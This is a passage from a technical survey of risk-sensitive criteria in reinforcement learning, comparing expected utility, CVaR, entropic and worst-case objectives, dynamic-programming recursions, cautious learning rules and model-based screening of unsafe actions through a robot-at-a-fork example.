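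Risk aversion alone does not distinguish expected utility from risk-sensitive criteria, because an agent with a concave utility function can be as cautious as one that uses CVaR. Expected utility differs in that each outcome contributes its probability times its utility, regardless of the other possible outcomes.

### The case for expected utility

One argument for expected utility is that its axioms are reasonable in themselves. For example, a possible phone call from an operator gives the robot no reason to think differently about the pit. The reversal also makes the robot's plans inconsistent over time. If the robot commits to a route before it knows whether the operator will call, it chooses the shortcut, but once it learns that no call is coming, it wants to switch.

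An older argument for maximising expected utility is that agents who do so fare better in the long run, because luck averages out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument has somewhat fallen out of favour. It is especially weak for trap states, since a robot in the pit gets no further gambles to offset its bad luck.

A more practical argument is that a utility function can already include the harm done by ruin. If the pit destroys the robot, the pit's utility should reflect every later task the robot will miss and any harm to people. In the example, the known path has the higher expected return if the pit is worth less than −80. A designer who objects to the shortcut may think that −50 is too high, in which case the direct remedy is to correct the number. A cautious criterion applied to the wrong number may work at this fork but fail at another.

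### Doubtful utilities and doubtful probabilities

The argument assumes that the designer can find the right costs. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs until a robot behaves cautiously can turn into "cost function hacking" and produce irrational behaviour. Geibel and Wysotzki had the same difficulty with penalties for explosions.

However, a risk-sensitive criterion still depends on the value the designer assigns to the pit. If that value were −20 instead of −50, the shortcut would be worth 12 under CVaR at α = 0.5, and the robot would cross. It would still refuse at any α below 0.4. The exact value stops mattering only when α is 0.1 or below, because the robot then refuses whenever the pit is worse than the known path.

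The case for a risk-sensitive criterion is stronger when the probabilities are uncertain. The shortcut is better on average only if the probability of the pit is below 1/7, or about 0.14. The robot's estimate of 0.1 is close to that threshold, and the robot has never taken the shortcut to test it. If the designer thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, an agent that maximises expected return averages these to 0.1 and still takes the shortcut, even though it would be worse on average at 0.15.

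Some risk-sensitive criteria guard against such errors. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that every *coherent* risk measure, a class that includes CVaR, equals the worst expected return over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as in the original. At α = 0.5, the probability of the pit can at most double, to 0.2, which makes the worst expected return 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6, the same value as before. So a designer who suspects the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two has a reason to use α = 0.5.

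The entropic criterion has a similar interpretation, in which an imaginary opponent may change the probabilities but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. At β = 0.02, the opponent's best move is to raise the probability of the pit to 0.31. This lowers the shortcut's expected return to −1.7, and adding the penalty of 8.4 gives 6.7. An agent can therefore satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still act as if its probabilities might be wrong.

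### Buchak's defence of risk-weighted utility

Some philosophers object that expected utility allows only one reason for risk aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of several cups equally but cares a great deal about being guaranteed a minimum. Both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility has to represent both with a concave utility function, as if the second person also got less out of the second cup.

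This can have absurd consequences for large gambles. Rabin (2000) proved that if an agent maximises expected utility and would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, it must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Similarly, under the entropic criterion with any β above about 0.038, the robot refuses the shortcut no matter how large the prize at the other end. An agent using CVaR at α = 0.5 would take the shortcut for a prize of 25.

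The best-known counterexample to expected utility comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who considered two choices. The first is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. The second is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the $5 million chance in the first choice and the certain million in the second. With u(0) = 0, the first preference implies that 0.10 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.11 × u($1 million), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function can produce both.

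According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a theorist can call the preferences irrational, redescribe the outcomes or give up expected utility. Redescribing might mean treating "nothing, with regret at having passed up a certain million" as worse than plain "nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection that such redescription could make expected utility theory trivial, since a theorist could excuse any pattern of choices by adding details to the outcomes.

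The philosopher Lara Buchak gives up expected utility. In Buchak (2017), *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, rational decisions depend on utilities, probabilities and also a separate attitude to risk. A risk function r represents this attitude. For an option with a bad and a good outcome, where the good one has probability p, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)]

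The agent starts from the guaranteed minimum and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p) instead of p. With more outcomes, it adds each further improvement weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A convex function such as r(p) = p² gives uncertain improvements less weight than expected utility does. At the fork, with utility equal to return, the shortcut is worth −50 + 0.81 × 70 = 6.7, so the robot refuses it even though each point of return adds the same utility.

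The same r explains the Allais choices if $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million. In the first choice, the $5 million gamble scores 0.020 and the $1 million gamble scores 0.012. In the second, the certain $1 million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.990.

CVaR is a case of Buchak's formula in which utility equals return and the risk function is zero up to p = 1 − α, then rises linearly to 1. Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, compare this form with r(p) = p², which gives some weight to the whole distribution. They criticise CVaR as "tail-only" because it ignores everything outside the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, the shortcut's CVaR is −50 whether the prize is 20 or 2,000.

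*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) describes an axiomatic basis for risk-sensitive criteria such as CVaR. In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari replaced expected utility's independence axiom with a similar condition about combining the sizes of outcomes instead of their probabilities. An agent that follows Yaari's axioms averages the returns themselves, but weights them by distorted probabilities. Someone who uses CVaR can therefore also justify that choice with axioms, so the dispute is about which axioms an agent should satisfy.

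Critics reply that independence is intuitively correct and that agents who violate it can make inconsistent plans or turn down free information. The Allais choices are evidence about people, and a designer may not want a robot to share every human preference. Buchak's theory is more clearly useful when the designer wants a guaranteed minimum for its own sake. If the designer is only concerned that the pit is very bad, assigning it a lower utility expresses that without violating any axiom.

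### What speaks for each criterion in practice

Expected return is the easiest criterion to optimise, and Majumdar and Pavone accept it where costs are known not to have a long tail. They illustrate where it fails with a passenger in an autonomous car, who would not be reassured to learn that the car does not crash on average.

Expected utility can express almost any attitude to the size of a loss, but the designer has to specify the utility function, and most utility functions make planning harder. If the agent applies the function to each reward separately, it can plan as usual, but it no longer maximizes the expected utility of the total return. If it applies the function to the total return, it generally cannot calculate a state's value from the values of the states that follow, as standard planning algorithms do.

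The entropic criterion is the exception, and this is its main practical advantage. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) reports that it is the only risk measure with a step-by-step equation of the usual kind. In 2015, García and Fernández considered it poorly suited to model-free learning, in which an agent learns from experience without a model of the environment. However, *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) has since presented a practical model-free algorithm that learned risk-sensitive policies with high returns on complex continuous tasks.

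However, β is hard to interpret, and its effect depends on the units of reward. At β = 0.01, the robot takes the shortcut. If a programmer multiplies all rewards by ten without changing β, the robot will no longer take it. CVaR does not have this problem, because multiplying all returns by ten also multiplies their CVaR by ten.

Engineers keep using mean minus variance, despite its defects, because they understand it. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) says that engineers in manufacturing and process control still prefer it because it has a single parameter and a direct connection to process variability. Penalising variance makes sense when deviations in either direction are bad, as with the thickness of a metal sheet, but less sense for a robot that might find an unusually good route. García and Fernández say that variance can understate rare but severe losses, and that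 optimising the criterion in a Markov decision process is NP-hard in general.

CVaR is easier to explain to someone who has to approve a robot, because "the average of the worst 5% of runs" is in the same units as the return. It also accounts for how bad the bad outcomes are, which a limit on their probability does not. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a machine costs at most 3 under one option but has a 20% chance of costing 10 billion under another. Comparing only the cost exceeded with probability 0.3 favors the second option, at 1.99 instead of 2, while CVaR favors the first. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision switched from this kind of rule, known as value at risk, to CVaR in its 2014 guidelines for assessing banks' market risk.

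Majumdar and Pavone recommend a wider family of criteria that includes CVaR. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover possible damage, and they ask what conditions a sensible rule for setting the deposit would meet. One condition is that running two robots together should never require a larger deposit than running them separately, since one may do well when the other fails. CVaR, the expected cost and the worst case meet all six conditions. The entropic criterion does not, partly because it depends on units. Majumdar and Pavone admit that the condition about two robots is hard to interpret for low-level control, where the parts of a cost may come from a single movement.

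Estimating CVaR takes a lot of data when α is small. At α = 0.01, only ten of 1,000 simulated runs contribute to the average. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the bound on the variance of a CVaR estimate grows with 1/α², so moving from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 can require up to 100 times as many samples for the same precision. Estimates of the entropic criterion also become less reliable as risk aversion increases.

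The worst-case criterion avoids this because it needs no probabilities, only a list of what could happen. Heger used it in Q̂-learning, an algorithm that records the lowest return the agent has found for each action. The update never raises an estimate:

Q̂(s, a) ← min{ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) }

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the inner maximum is over the next actions a′. One unlucky result, however rare, therefore lowers an action's value permanently. The agent also has to experience that result before the value drops, unless it learns in a simulator. García and Fernández report that when Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 on a grid world with a cliff, it was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

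A worst-case criterion gives no useful guidance when any action could conceivably end in disaster. Noorani (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity*, points out that people in the United States travel by car even though doing so carries a daily risk of death of somewhat less than one in a million. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example of an autonomous car that never leaves the garage because its only goal is not to crash. The criterion is more useful when the designer can limit the outcomes considered to those that are realistic and bad enough to rule an action out.

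All these values also leave out what the robot would learn by crossing. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) score a policy by the best result in several tries, and find that agents trained this way explore without an exploration bonus. If the robot could try each route once and keep the better result, it would get 20 under model A and 10 under model B, an average of 19. This is well above the 13 for crossing once, but it assumes the robot can come back from the pit and try again.

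## Applying a risk criterion over many steps

A robot may make thousands of decisions in a run, and each one affects what it can do next. The number of possible sequences of events grows exponentially with the length of the run, so an agent can't plan by listing them all. Standard algorithms plan backwards from the last step instead. Planning backwards works for only a few risk criteria. With others, an agent can overrate its safety, abandon its plans or even give up reward to avoid learning something.

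### Planning backwards

For expected return without discounting, the recursion is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s′) = max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The sum runs over the possible next states, and V is zero after the last step. The algorithm calculates V for the final decision, then uses it to calculate V for the decision before, and so on.

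This works because an average of averages is the overall average. In the earlier example, there is a 0.4 probability that an operator calls the robot away to a job worth 20, and otherwise the robot takes its chosen route. If that route is the shortcut, worth 13 on average, the robot's position is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 13 = 15.8. Averaging over the final outcomes directly gives the same number.

The entropic criterion has a recursion of the same kind:

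Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (1/β) ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−βV(s′))

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the rewards an agent has already collected become a common factor that can't change its ranking of later actions. At β = 0.02, the shortcut is worth 6.7 and the job 20. The recursion combines them into 11.6, the same value the formula gives for the whole gamble. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* points out that one policy is then optimal for the whole problem and for every later part of it. The version in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) applies the same exponential average to a policy's random choices, so random exploration itself counts as risk.

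Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that for a fixed number of steps and no discounting, an algorithm can optimise only these two kinds of criterion exactly in this way. Keeping the whole distribution of returns for each state, instead of one number, does not add any others, but it does let an algorithm estimate the CVaR of a given policy, with an error that grows at most with the square of the number of steps.

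### Why CVaR of the total return needs memory

Under CVaR at α = 0.5, the robot in the operator example plans to take the shortcut but switches to the known path once it learns that no call is coming. A backward recursion starts at the fork and selects the known path there, so it never finds the original plan, which is worth 11.6. The right choice at the fork depends on what else could have happened on the way there.

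The CVaR formula penalises returns below a threshold η, and one solution is to keep η fixed and track the rewards so far. The best η for the robot's original plan is 20. The known path falls short of this by 10, while the shortcut falls short by 70 with probability 0.1, or 7 on average. A robot that keeps η at 20 therefore still takes the shortcut after learning that no call is coming. Over a longer run, it also needs its total reward so far to know how close it is to the threshold. This method is correct, but the total can take a continuous range of values, and many researchers have considered the method too slow in practice.

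In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow, Tamar and colleagues tried keeping track of the risk level α instead. They first showed that CVaR is robust to wrong probabilities over many steps, as it is for a single gamble. An imaginary opponent may multiply the transition probabilities at each step, as long as the product of the multipliers along any path is at most 1/α. The worst expected return the opponent can cause equals the CVaR of the total return.

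At α = 0.5 the opponent's budget is a factor of 2 for the whole run. Suppose it spends part of this on making sure that the operator never calls, which raises that probability from 0.6 to 1, a factor of 1.67. It then has a factor of only 1.2 left for the pit. At the fork, the robot should therefore use α = 1/1.2, or about 0.83, instead of 0.5. At this relaxed level the shortcut is worth 11.6, so the robot follows its original plan. In general, each step updates the risk level:

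CVaR at level α = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) × (CVaR from s′ at level αξ(s′))

Here ξ(s′) is the opponent's multiplier for next state s′. No multiplier may exceed 1/α, and the altered probabilities must still sum to 1. Because α lies between 0 and 1, it is easier to divide into a grid than a running total. Chow and colleagues turned the formula into a planning algorithm by choosing the best action separately at every risk level, and they believed the algorithm found optimal policies for all levels at once.

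### Where the popular recursion fails

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the algorithm can fail however fine the grid is. In its counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent lands in state X or state Y with equal probability. In Y it receives 10. In X it can take 0 for certain or gamble, winning 100 with probability 0.6 and losing 50 with probability 0.4. The CVaR of its whole return is −14 if it gambles and 0 if it takes the 0. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

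The error comes from the order of the choices. The agent must choose one action for X before the opponent picks the worst probabilities for that action. The recursion instead finds a separate best action in X for each risk level, as if the agent could respond after seeing how the opponent had used its budget. Taking the certain 0 at risk levels below 0.6 and the gamble at higher levels would keep the value at 4 or more, but no real policy can do both. The two actions tie at the level that produces the 4, so a program might even select the gamble.

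Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms that rely on the same step, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The robustness result still holds, and so does the recursion for evaluating a policy that does not depend on the risk level. However, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows that the recursion can also misjudge policies that do depend on the risk level. The recursion's value is never below the true CVaR, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. Godbout and Durand also constructed an environment in which no single policy that depends on the risk level is optimal for every starting level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level a designer needs.

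### Applying the criterion at every step

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz distinguish criteria that apply to the total return from *nested* ones, which an agent applies again at every step. With a nested criterion, the agent first reduces the possible results of the last step to one number, then treats that number as a certain reward when it evaluates the step before. This structure guarantees that backward planning works and that the agent has no reason to abandon its plan later.

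However, nesting makes the criterion more cautious. With nested CVaR at α = 0.5, the shortcut is worth 6 once the robot knows that no call is coming. One step earlier, the robot faces 6 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4. The worst half of these outcomes is all 6s, so the position is worth 6 instead of 11.6. The imaginary opponent's budget of 2 renews at every step, so over ten steps the opponent could make a disastrous sequence up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Chow and colleagues describe nested risk as very conservative for this reason.

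A nested value also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If the robot found out about the operator and the pit in a single step, the same gamble would be worth 11.6. Running the control loop twice as fast can therefore make the robot more cautious, even if α stays the same.

The entropic criterion avoids this problem only when rewards are not discounted. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) shows that with discounting, its plans can become inconsistent over time. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so a fixed β has the effect of a smaller value, βγᵗ, on rewards t steps away. With β = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, a robot at the fork does not take the shortcut. If the fork is six steps away, the effective β is 0.0106, just below the switching point of 0.011, so the robot plans to take the shortcut. When it reaches the fork, it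 recalculates with β = 0.02 and decides not to take it.

The agent could stick to its plan by remembering how many steps have passed. The alternative is to nest the entropic criterion and discount each nested value. According to *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), this guarantees an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses this nested form to learn from recorded data, where the agent does not explore.

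### Why ordinary rewards cannot express caution

A designer cannot, in general, make an agent risk-averse just by changing its rewards, although this would be simpler than changing the algorithm. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a designer wants a new reward whose total ranks every possible history as the old total does, but is a concave function of it, so that the agent becomes risk-averse. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, the new total can only be the old total multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, which leaves the agent's attitude to risk unchanged.

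Skalse and Abate explain the result this way: a risk-averse agent may need to consider what it has already earned. A robot with 1,000 points might reasonably accept a gamble that it would refuse with 10, but a Markovian reward is the same in both cases. The entropic recursion is consistent with the theorem because it changes how the algorithm combines rewards, not the rewards themselves.

The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment rules out. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible past, a designer can build the curve into the final rewards. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the rewards wouldn't work in a different one. The theorem also concerns rankings of all policies. If the designer already knows which fixed policy the agent should follow, some reward will make it optimal.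 Skalse and Abate found a similar limit for tasks about what the agent *could* do, such as Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that a robot always be able to get home. A reward can express such a task in one known environment but usually not in all environments.

### Learning rules with built-in caution

An agent without a model has to learn cautious values from experience. The most extreme rule for doing this is Heger's Q̂-learning, which keeps the lowest return found for each action. According to García and Fernández, an agent using it never reached the goal in Gaskett's cliff test, where movement was partly random. If every route involves some chance of a fall, the lowest return for each will eventually come from a fall, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

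Gaskett proposed a compromise with a pessimism parameter κ between 0 and 1. After each step, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ[(1 − κ) max Q(s′, a′) + κ min Q(s′, a′)]

With κ = 0, this rule is standard Q-learning, which calculates values as if the agent will choose its best next action. With κ = 0.5, the agent reached the goal in some runs but was otherwise as pessimistic as Heger's.

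For example, suppose a robot walks along a corridor beside a cliff, where nothing is random. In each square it can step forward or step off the edge, which gives −100, and the last forward step gives +100. With κ = 0.5 and no discounting, a forward step has a value of 100 in the last square, and 0, −50 and −75 in the three squares before it, counting backwards. Yet the robot can get a return of 100 from any of these squares by walking forward. The rule weights the robot's own worst action as if it would happen half the time, and the resulting error grows with distance from the end of the corridor.

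Heger also proposed ignoring the lowest returns if their probability is below a cut-off. This prevents very unlikely events from determining the choice, but with a cut-off just above 0.1, the robot at the fork would ignore the pit completely.

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) adjusted how strongly an agent learns from prediction errors. The prediction error, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), is the difference between what the agent just experienced and what it expected. Their rule multiplies positive errors by 1 − w and negative errors by 1 + w, so for w above 0 the agent learns more from disappointments. If the shortcut ends in the pit on a random 10% of crossings, its estimated value settles at 13 for w = 0 and at 2.5 for w = 0.5. The estimate falls below the known path's value of 10 when w exceeds 0.2.

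The rule needs little extra computation, but its estimate stabilizes only after many crossings, including many falls. It therefore suits a simulator better than a single physical robot. García and Fernández also object that the agent no longer has an estimate of the true long-term value of its actions, because the rule replaces it with a cautious one.

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) describes a newer algorithm with separate controllers for safety and cost. The emergency controller is meant to keep the system in a set of safe states, and the regular controller to reduce its running cost. For a fixed pair of policies, the probability of staying safe for n steps eventually shrinks like Λⁿ. The chance of surviving 1,000 steps is roughly 37% at Λ = 0.999 and 90% at Λ = 0.9999. The emergency controller maximises Λ,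 assuming the regular controller follows the policy that is worst for safety. Because survival probabilities multiply from step to step, the problem has an exponential criterion and a usable recursion. The algorithm learns the emergency values quickly and the regular values slowly, so it can update the regular values as if the emergency values had nearly settled.

Lin and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges and tested it in a grid world and on a simulated car that drives to a goal. The proof does not cover harm done before convergence. They assume that every action leaves some chance of a safe next state and that the system can move between any two safe states. If model B is correct, the shortcut breaks the first assumption.

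### How the horizon changes exploration

Exploring is worth more when the agent can use what it learns for longer. Suppose the robot passes the fork in each of ten rounds. The known path gives 10 per round. Under model A the shortcut gives 20 per round, and under model B the first crossing gives −50 and the robot gets nothing afterwards. If p is the probability the robot assigns to model B, crossing at once has an expected return of 200(1 − p) − 50p, compared with 100 for never crossing. The robot should cross if p is below 40%, whereas in a single round p must be below 14.3%. As the number of rounds grows, this limit approaches 50%.

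The risk criterion determines whether a longer horizon makes the robot accept more risk. The table gives the highest p at which crossing in the first round is better than never crossing.

| Criterion applied to the total return | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 14.3% | 40% |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 7.1% | 20% |
| Entropic at β = 0.02 | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Worst case | 0% | 0% |

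CVaR at α = 0.5 halves the limit in both columns because it counts the pit as twice as likely. The entropic criterion becomes more cautious because β stays the same while the stakes grow tenfold. At p = 10%, it produces a strange schedule in which the robot follows the known path for seven rounds and crosses with three left. An earlier crossing would put too many future rounds at risk, and a later one would earn too little even if it succeeded.

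All this assumes that the danger comes from ignorance, so that one success shows the crossing is safe. If the robot instead has an independent chance of slipping on every crossing, a longer horizon makes an expected-return maximiser more careful. With ten rounds ahead, it should cross in the first only if the chance of slipping is below about 5%, because it would lose the rewards of nine later rounds if it fell and learn nothing if it succeeded. An agent that mistakes this recurring risk for ignorance could accept a chance of slipping eight times too high.

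### One robot for a long time, or many robots once

Expected return averages over many possible runs, but a robot carries out only one. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a coin-toss game. An agent starts with 100 points and stakes its whole total every round. Heads adds 50% and tails removes 40%, so the expected total grows by 5% per round. After two rounds, the four equally likely totals are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but only one agent in four has more than it started with. One win and one loss multiply the total by 0.9, so a typical agent loses about 5% per round. The average grows only because a few agents reach extremely large totals. A standard learning algorithm trained on the game learned policies that shrank the agent's total.

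The example is a good reason not to maximise expected points in this game, but an agent can still maximise expected utility. If its utility is the logarithm of its points, it would stake a quarter of them in each round and typically gain about 0.6% per round.

Having many robots also changes the value of exploring. Suppose ten robots each pass the fork once, and one can go ahead as a scout while the others wait. If model A is correct, each robot gains 10 points over the known path. If model B is correct, only the scout loses, by 60 points. Sending the scout raises expected return if p is below 62.5%, compared with a threshold of 40% for one robot passing ten times. Sending all ten together would lose this advantage, because they would all end up in the pit if model B is correct.

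### Paying not to know

In the operator example, a robot that uses CVaR at α = 0.5 and chooses its route before learning whether the operator will call values its position at 11.6. If it learns first, it will take the known path whenever no call comes. It then expects 10 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4. The worst half of this distribution is all 10s, so the robot values its position at only 10. It would therefore give up as much as 1.6 points to avoid finding out before it chooses.

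An agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information. Good (1967), in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, proved that free information cannot lower such an agent's expected utility. The agent can choose the best action for each possible message instead of the one action that is best on average, and it can always ignore the message. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued the converse, that an agent that violates the independence axiom will sometimes prefer to refuse free information.

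A CVaR agent can still value information. If the robot could find out from a safe distance which model is correct, it would get 20 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.5 this has a CVaR of 18, which is 8 more than the known path. The same information would raise an expected-return maximiser's expected return from 13 to 19, a gain of 6. The CVaR robot may therefore give up more return than the expected-return maximiser to learn about the danger itself. In the operator example, it gives up return to avoid news that would make it abandon a plan it currently prefers.

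If the robot remembers the threshold of 20, the aversion disappears, because the robot takes the shortcut whatever it hears. But it must then carry out a choice that its criterion would reject if applied afresh at the fork. Nesting doesn't remove the aversion, since the robot's position is still worth 11.6 if everything happens in one step and 10 if the news comes first. The undiscounted entropic criterion has neither problem, because it is a form of expected utility.

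### When caution ends exploration

If the robot refuses the shortcut, it learns nothing about it, so its belief in model B stays at 0.1 and it refuses again in the next round. A robot that applies CVaR at α = 0.5 to each round separately therefore never crosses and collects 100 points in ten rounds. If it applied the same criterion to the ten-round total, it would value crossing at 150 and take the shortcut. Much of the excess caution here comes from looking only one round ahead, so the first remedy is to count the later benefit of what the robot learns.

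That only moves the limit. With p at 0.3, crossing has an expected return of 125 over the ten rounds, but its CVaR is only 50, so the robot never leaves the known path. For its choice to change, it needs evidence it can get without crossing, such as recorded data, a teacher's advice or a view of the shortcut from a safe distance.

Nishimori and colleagues instead use the best result in M tries as their objective, which makes exploring worthwhile in itself. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the agent is 75% sure that the first action is the good one. With one try, it should always choose the first action. With two tries drawn from the same policy, it should choose the first action only 75% of the time, which raises the chance of finding the good action from 75% to 81%.

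They built this objective into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and allowed M to take fractional values. On a set of small arcade games, the resulting algorithm did better than PPO with a bonus for random behaviour, and it did best with M between 1.2 and 1.4. On Craftax, a larger survival game, it was competitive with a carefully tuned version of PPO with the bonus.

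These results come from games that the agent can restart. The algorithm uses what it has learned to estimate the reward the other tries would have produced, instead of repeating an action from the same state. Scoring only the best try counteracts excessive caution where mistakes do little harm, but it would steer a robot towards a trap it could not escape.

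## Predicting an action's outcome under rival models of the environment

The robot at the fork already has two models of the shortcut and a probability for each. Most agents must learn their models from data and then use them to judge actions that the data may hardly cover.

### The screening procedure

Screening an action takes five steps:

1. Collect several models that fit what the agent has observed.
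2. Under each model, simulate the candidate action and what follows it.
3. Record the harm in each simulation, such as the probability of reaching a trap state.
4. Combine these predictions into one number, for example their average, a quantile or the worst of them.
5. Flag the action if the number exceeds a limit.

At the fork, the harm is the probability of ending in the pit, which is 0 under model A and 1 under model B. The belief-weighted average is 0.1. The 80% quantile is 0, because the robot's belief in model A is 90%. The 95% quantile and the worst case are both 1. With a limit of 0.2, the robot may cross if it uses the average or the 80% quantile, but not if it uses the 95% quantile or the worst case.

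The simulation needs an assumption about what the agent does after the candidate action. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent will choose the actions it believes are safest. The result shows whether the agent could still avoid danger, but it understates the risk if the agent pursues rewards instead.

Averaging the models before simulating can make an unsafe policy look safe, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample.

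### Building the set of models

The most direct method is Bayesian. The agent gives each model a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability that the model assigned to the observed data, and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior, its updated belief. If models A and B predicted all the robot's past observations equally well, the robot's belief of 0.1 in model B is the prior its designer chose.

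In a small environment, the agent can learn transition probabilities by counting. Mitta and colleagues use Dirichlet distributions, which hold one number for each possible next state after a given action. The agent starts with prior numbers and adds 1 to a state's number each time the action leads to that state. The estimated probability of a state is its number divided by the total, and the estimate becomes more certain as the total grows. Suppose an action has five possible next states, one of them unsafe, and every number starts at 1. The estimated risk is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.16. After 95 harmless tries, the estimated risk is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

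To decide whether to flag an action, Mitta and colleagues combine the mean m and variance V of the estimated risk:

m + √(V × C/(1 − C))

C is the confidence the designer requires. By Cantelli's inequality, the agent can be at least this confident that the risk is below the value the formula gives. With C = 0.9, that value is 0.69 before any tries and 0.04 after 95 harmless ones. The agent requires less confidence as it revisits a state, so it eventually tries actions it is less sure about.

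The experiment tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with a slippery bridge, where 4% of moves go in a wrong direction. The agent could recognise unsafe squares up to two steps away, but it had to learn how its own moves worked. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Prior knowledge of moves | Risk limit | Episodes | Successes | Entries into unsafe squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
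| None | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | – | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

The strict limit backfired when the agent had no prior knowledge. Near an unsafe square, it flagged every action as dangerous, so it took the one with the lowest estimated risk. The first action it tried without harm then looked slightly safer than the rest, and the agent repeated it on every visit. In one square that action was "stay", and the agent remained there until it slipped off.

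The weak prior did best on safety, although it was less accurate than the strongest one. It put the chance of moving in the intended direction at 75% instead of 96%, which probably made the agent overestimate its risks. But when Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, an agent with the weak prior and the same limit succeeded only 17.6 times in 500 episodes, so the same bias can also keep an agent from completing its task.

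Counting does not work when the agent rarely sees the same state twice, as with camera images. Researchers then usually train an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that a single network tends to be overconfident about inputs unlike its training data, whereas disagreement between networks is a sign that they are extrapolating. The designer has to decide whether the agent should seek or avoid states where the networks disagree. Plan2Explore rewards the agent for reaching such states, while MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward there.

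The share of networks that predict harm isn't necessarily the probability of harm, because the networks are not random draws from a posterior. Even real draws can miss a danger. If the robot samples ten models from its belief, there is a 35% chance that none of them is model B, and it needs 29 samples to bring that chance below 5%. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a policy to satisfy its safety constraints under every model in a finite sample. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, this keeps the agent safe throughout learning with high probability, and they tested it on a physical robot.

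A credal set is a set of probability distributions with no weights attached. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build one by keeping every crash probability that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. In their driving experiments, they keep a probability if it makes the data at least 0.15 times as likely as the best-fitting one does. If a car has crossed a square k times without crashing, the highest crash probability in the set is 1 − 0.15^(1/k), which is 85% after one crossing, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. The method needs no prior, but the designer has to choose the cut-off.

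### Chance within a model and disagreement between models

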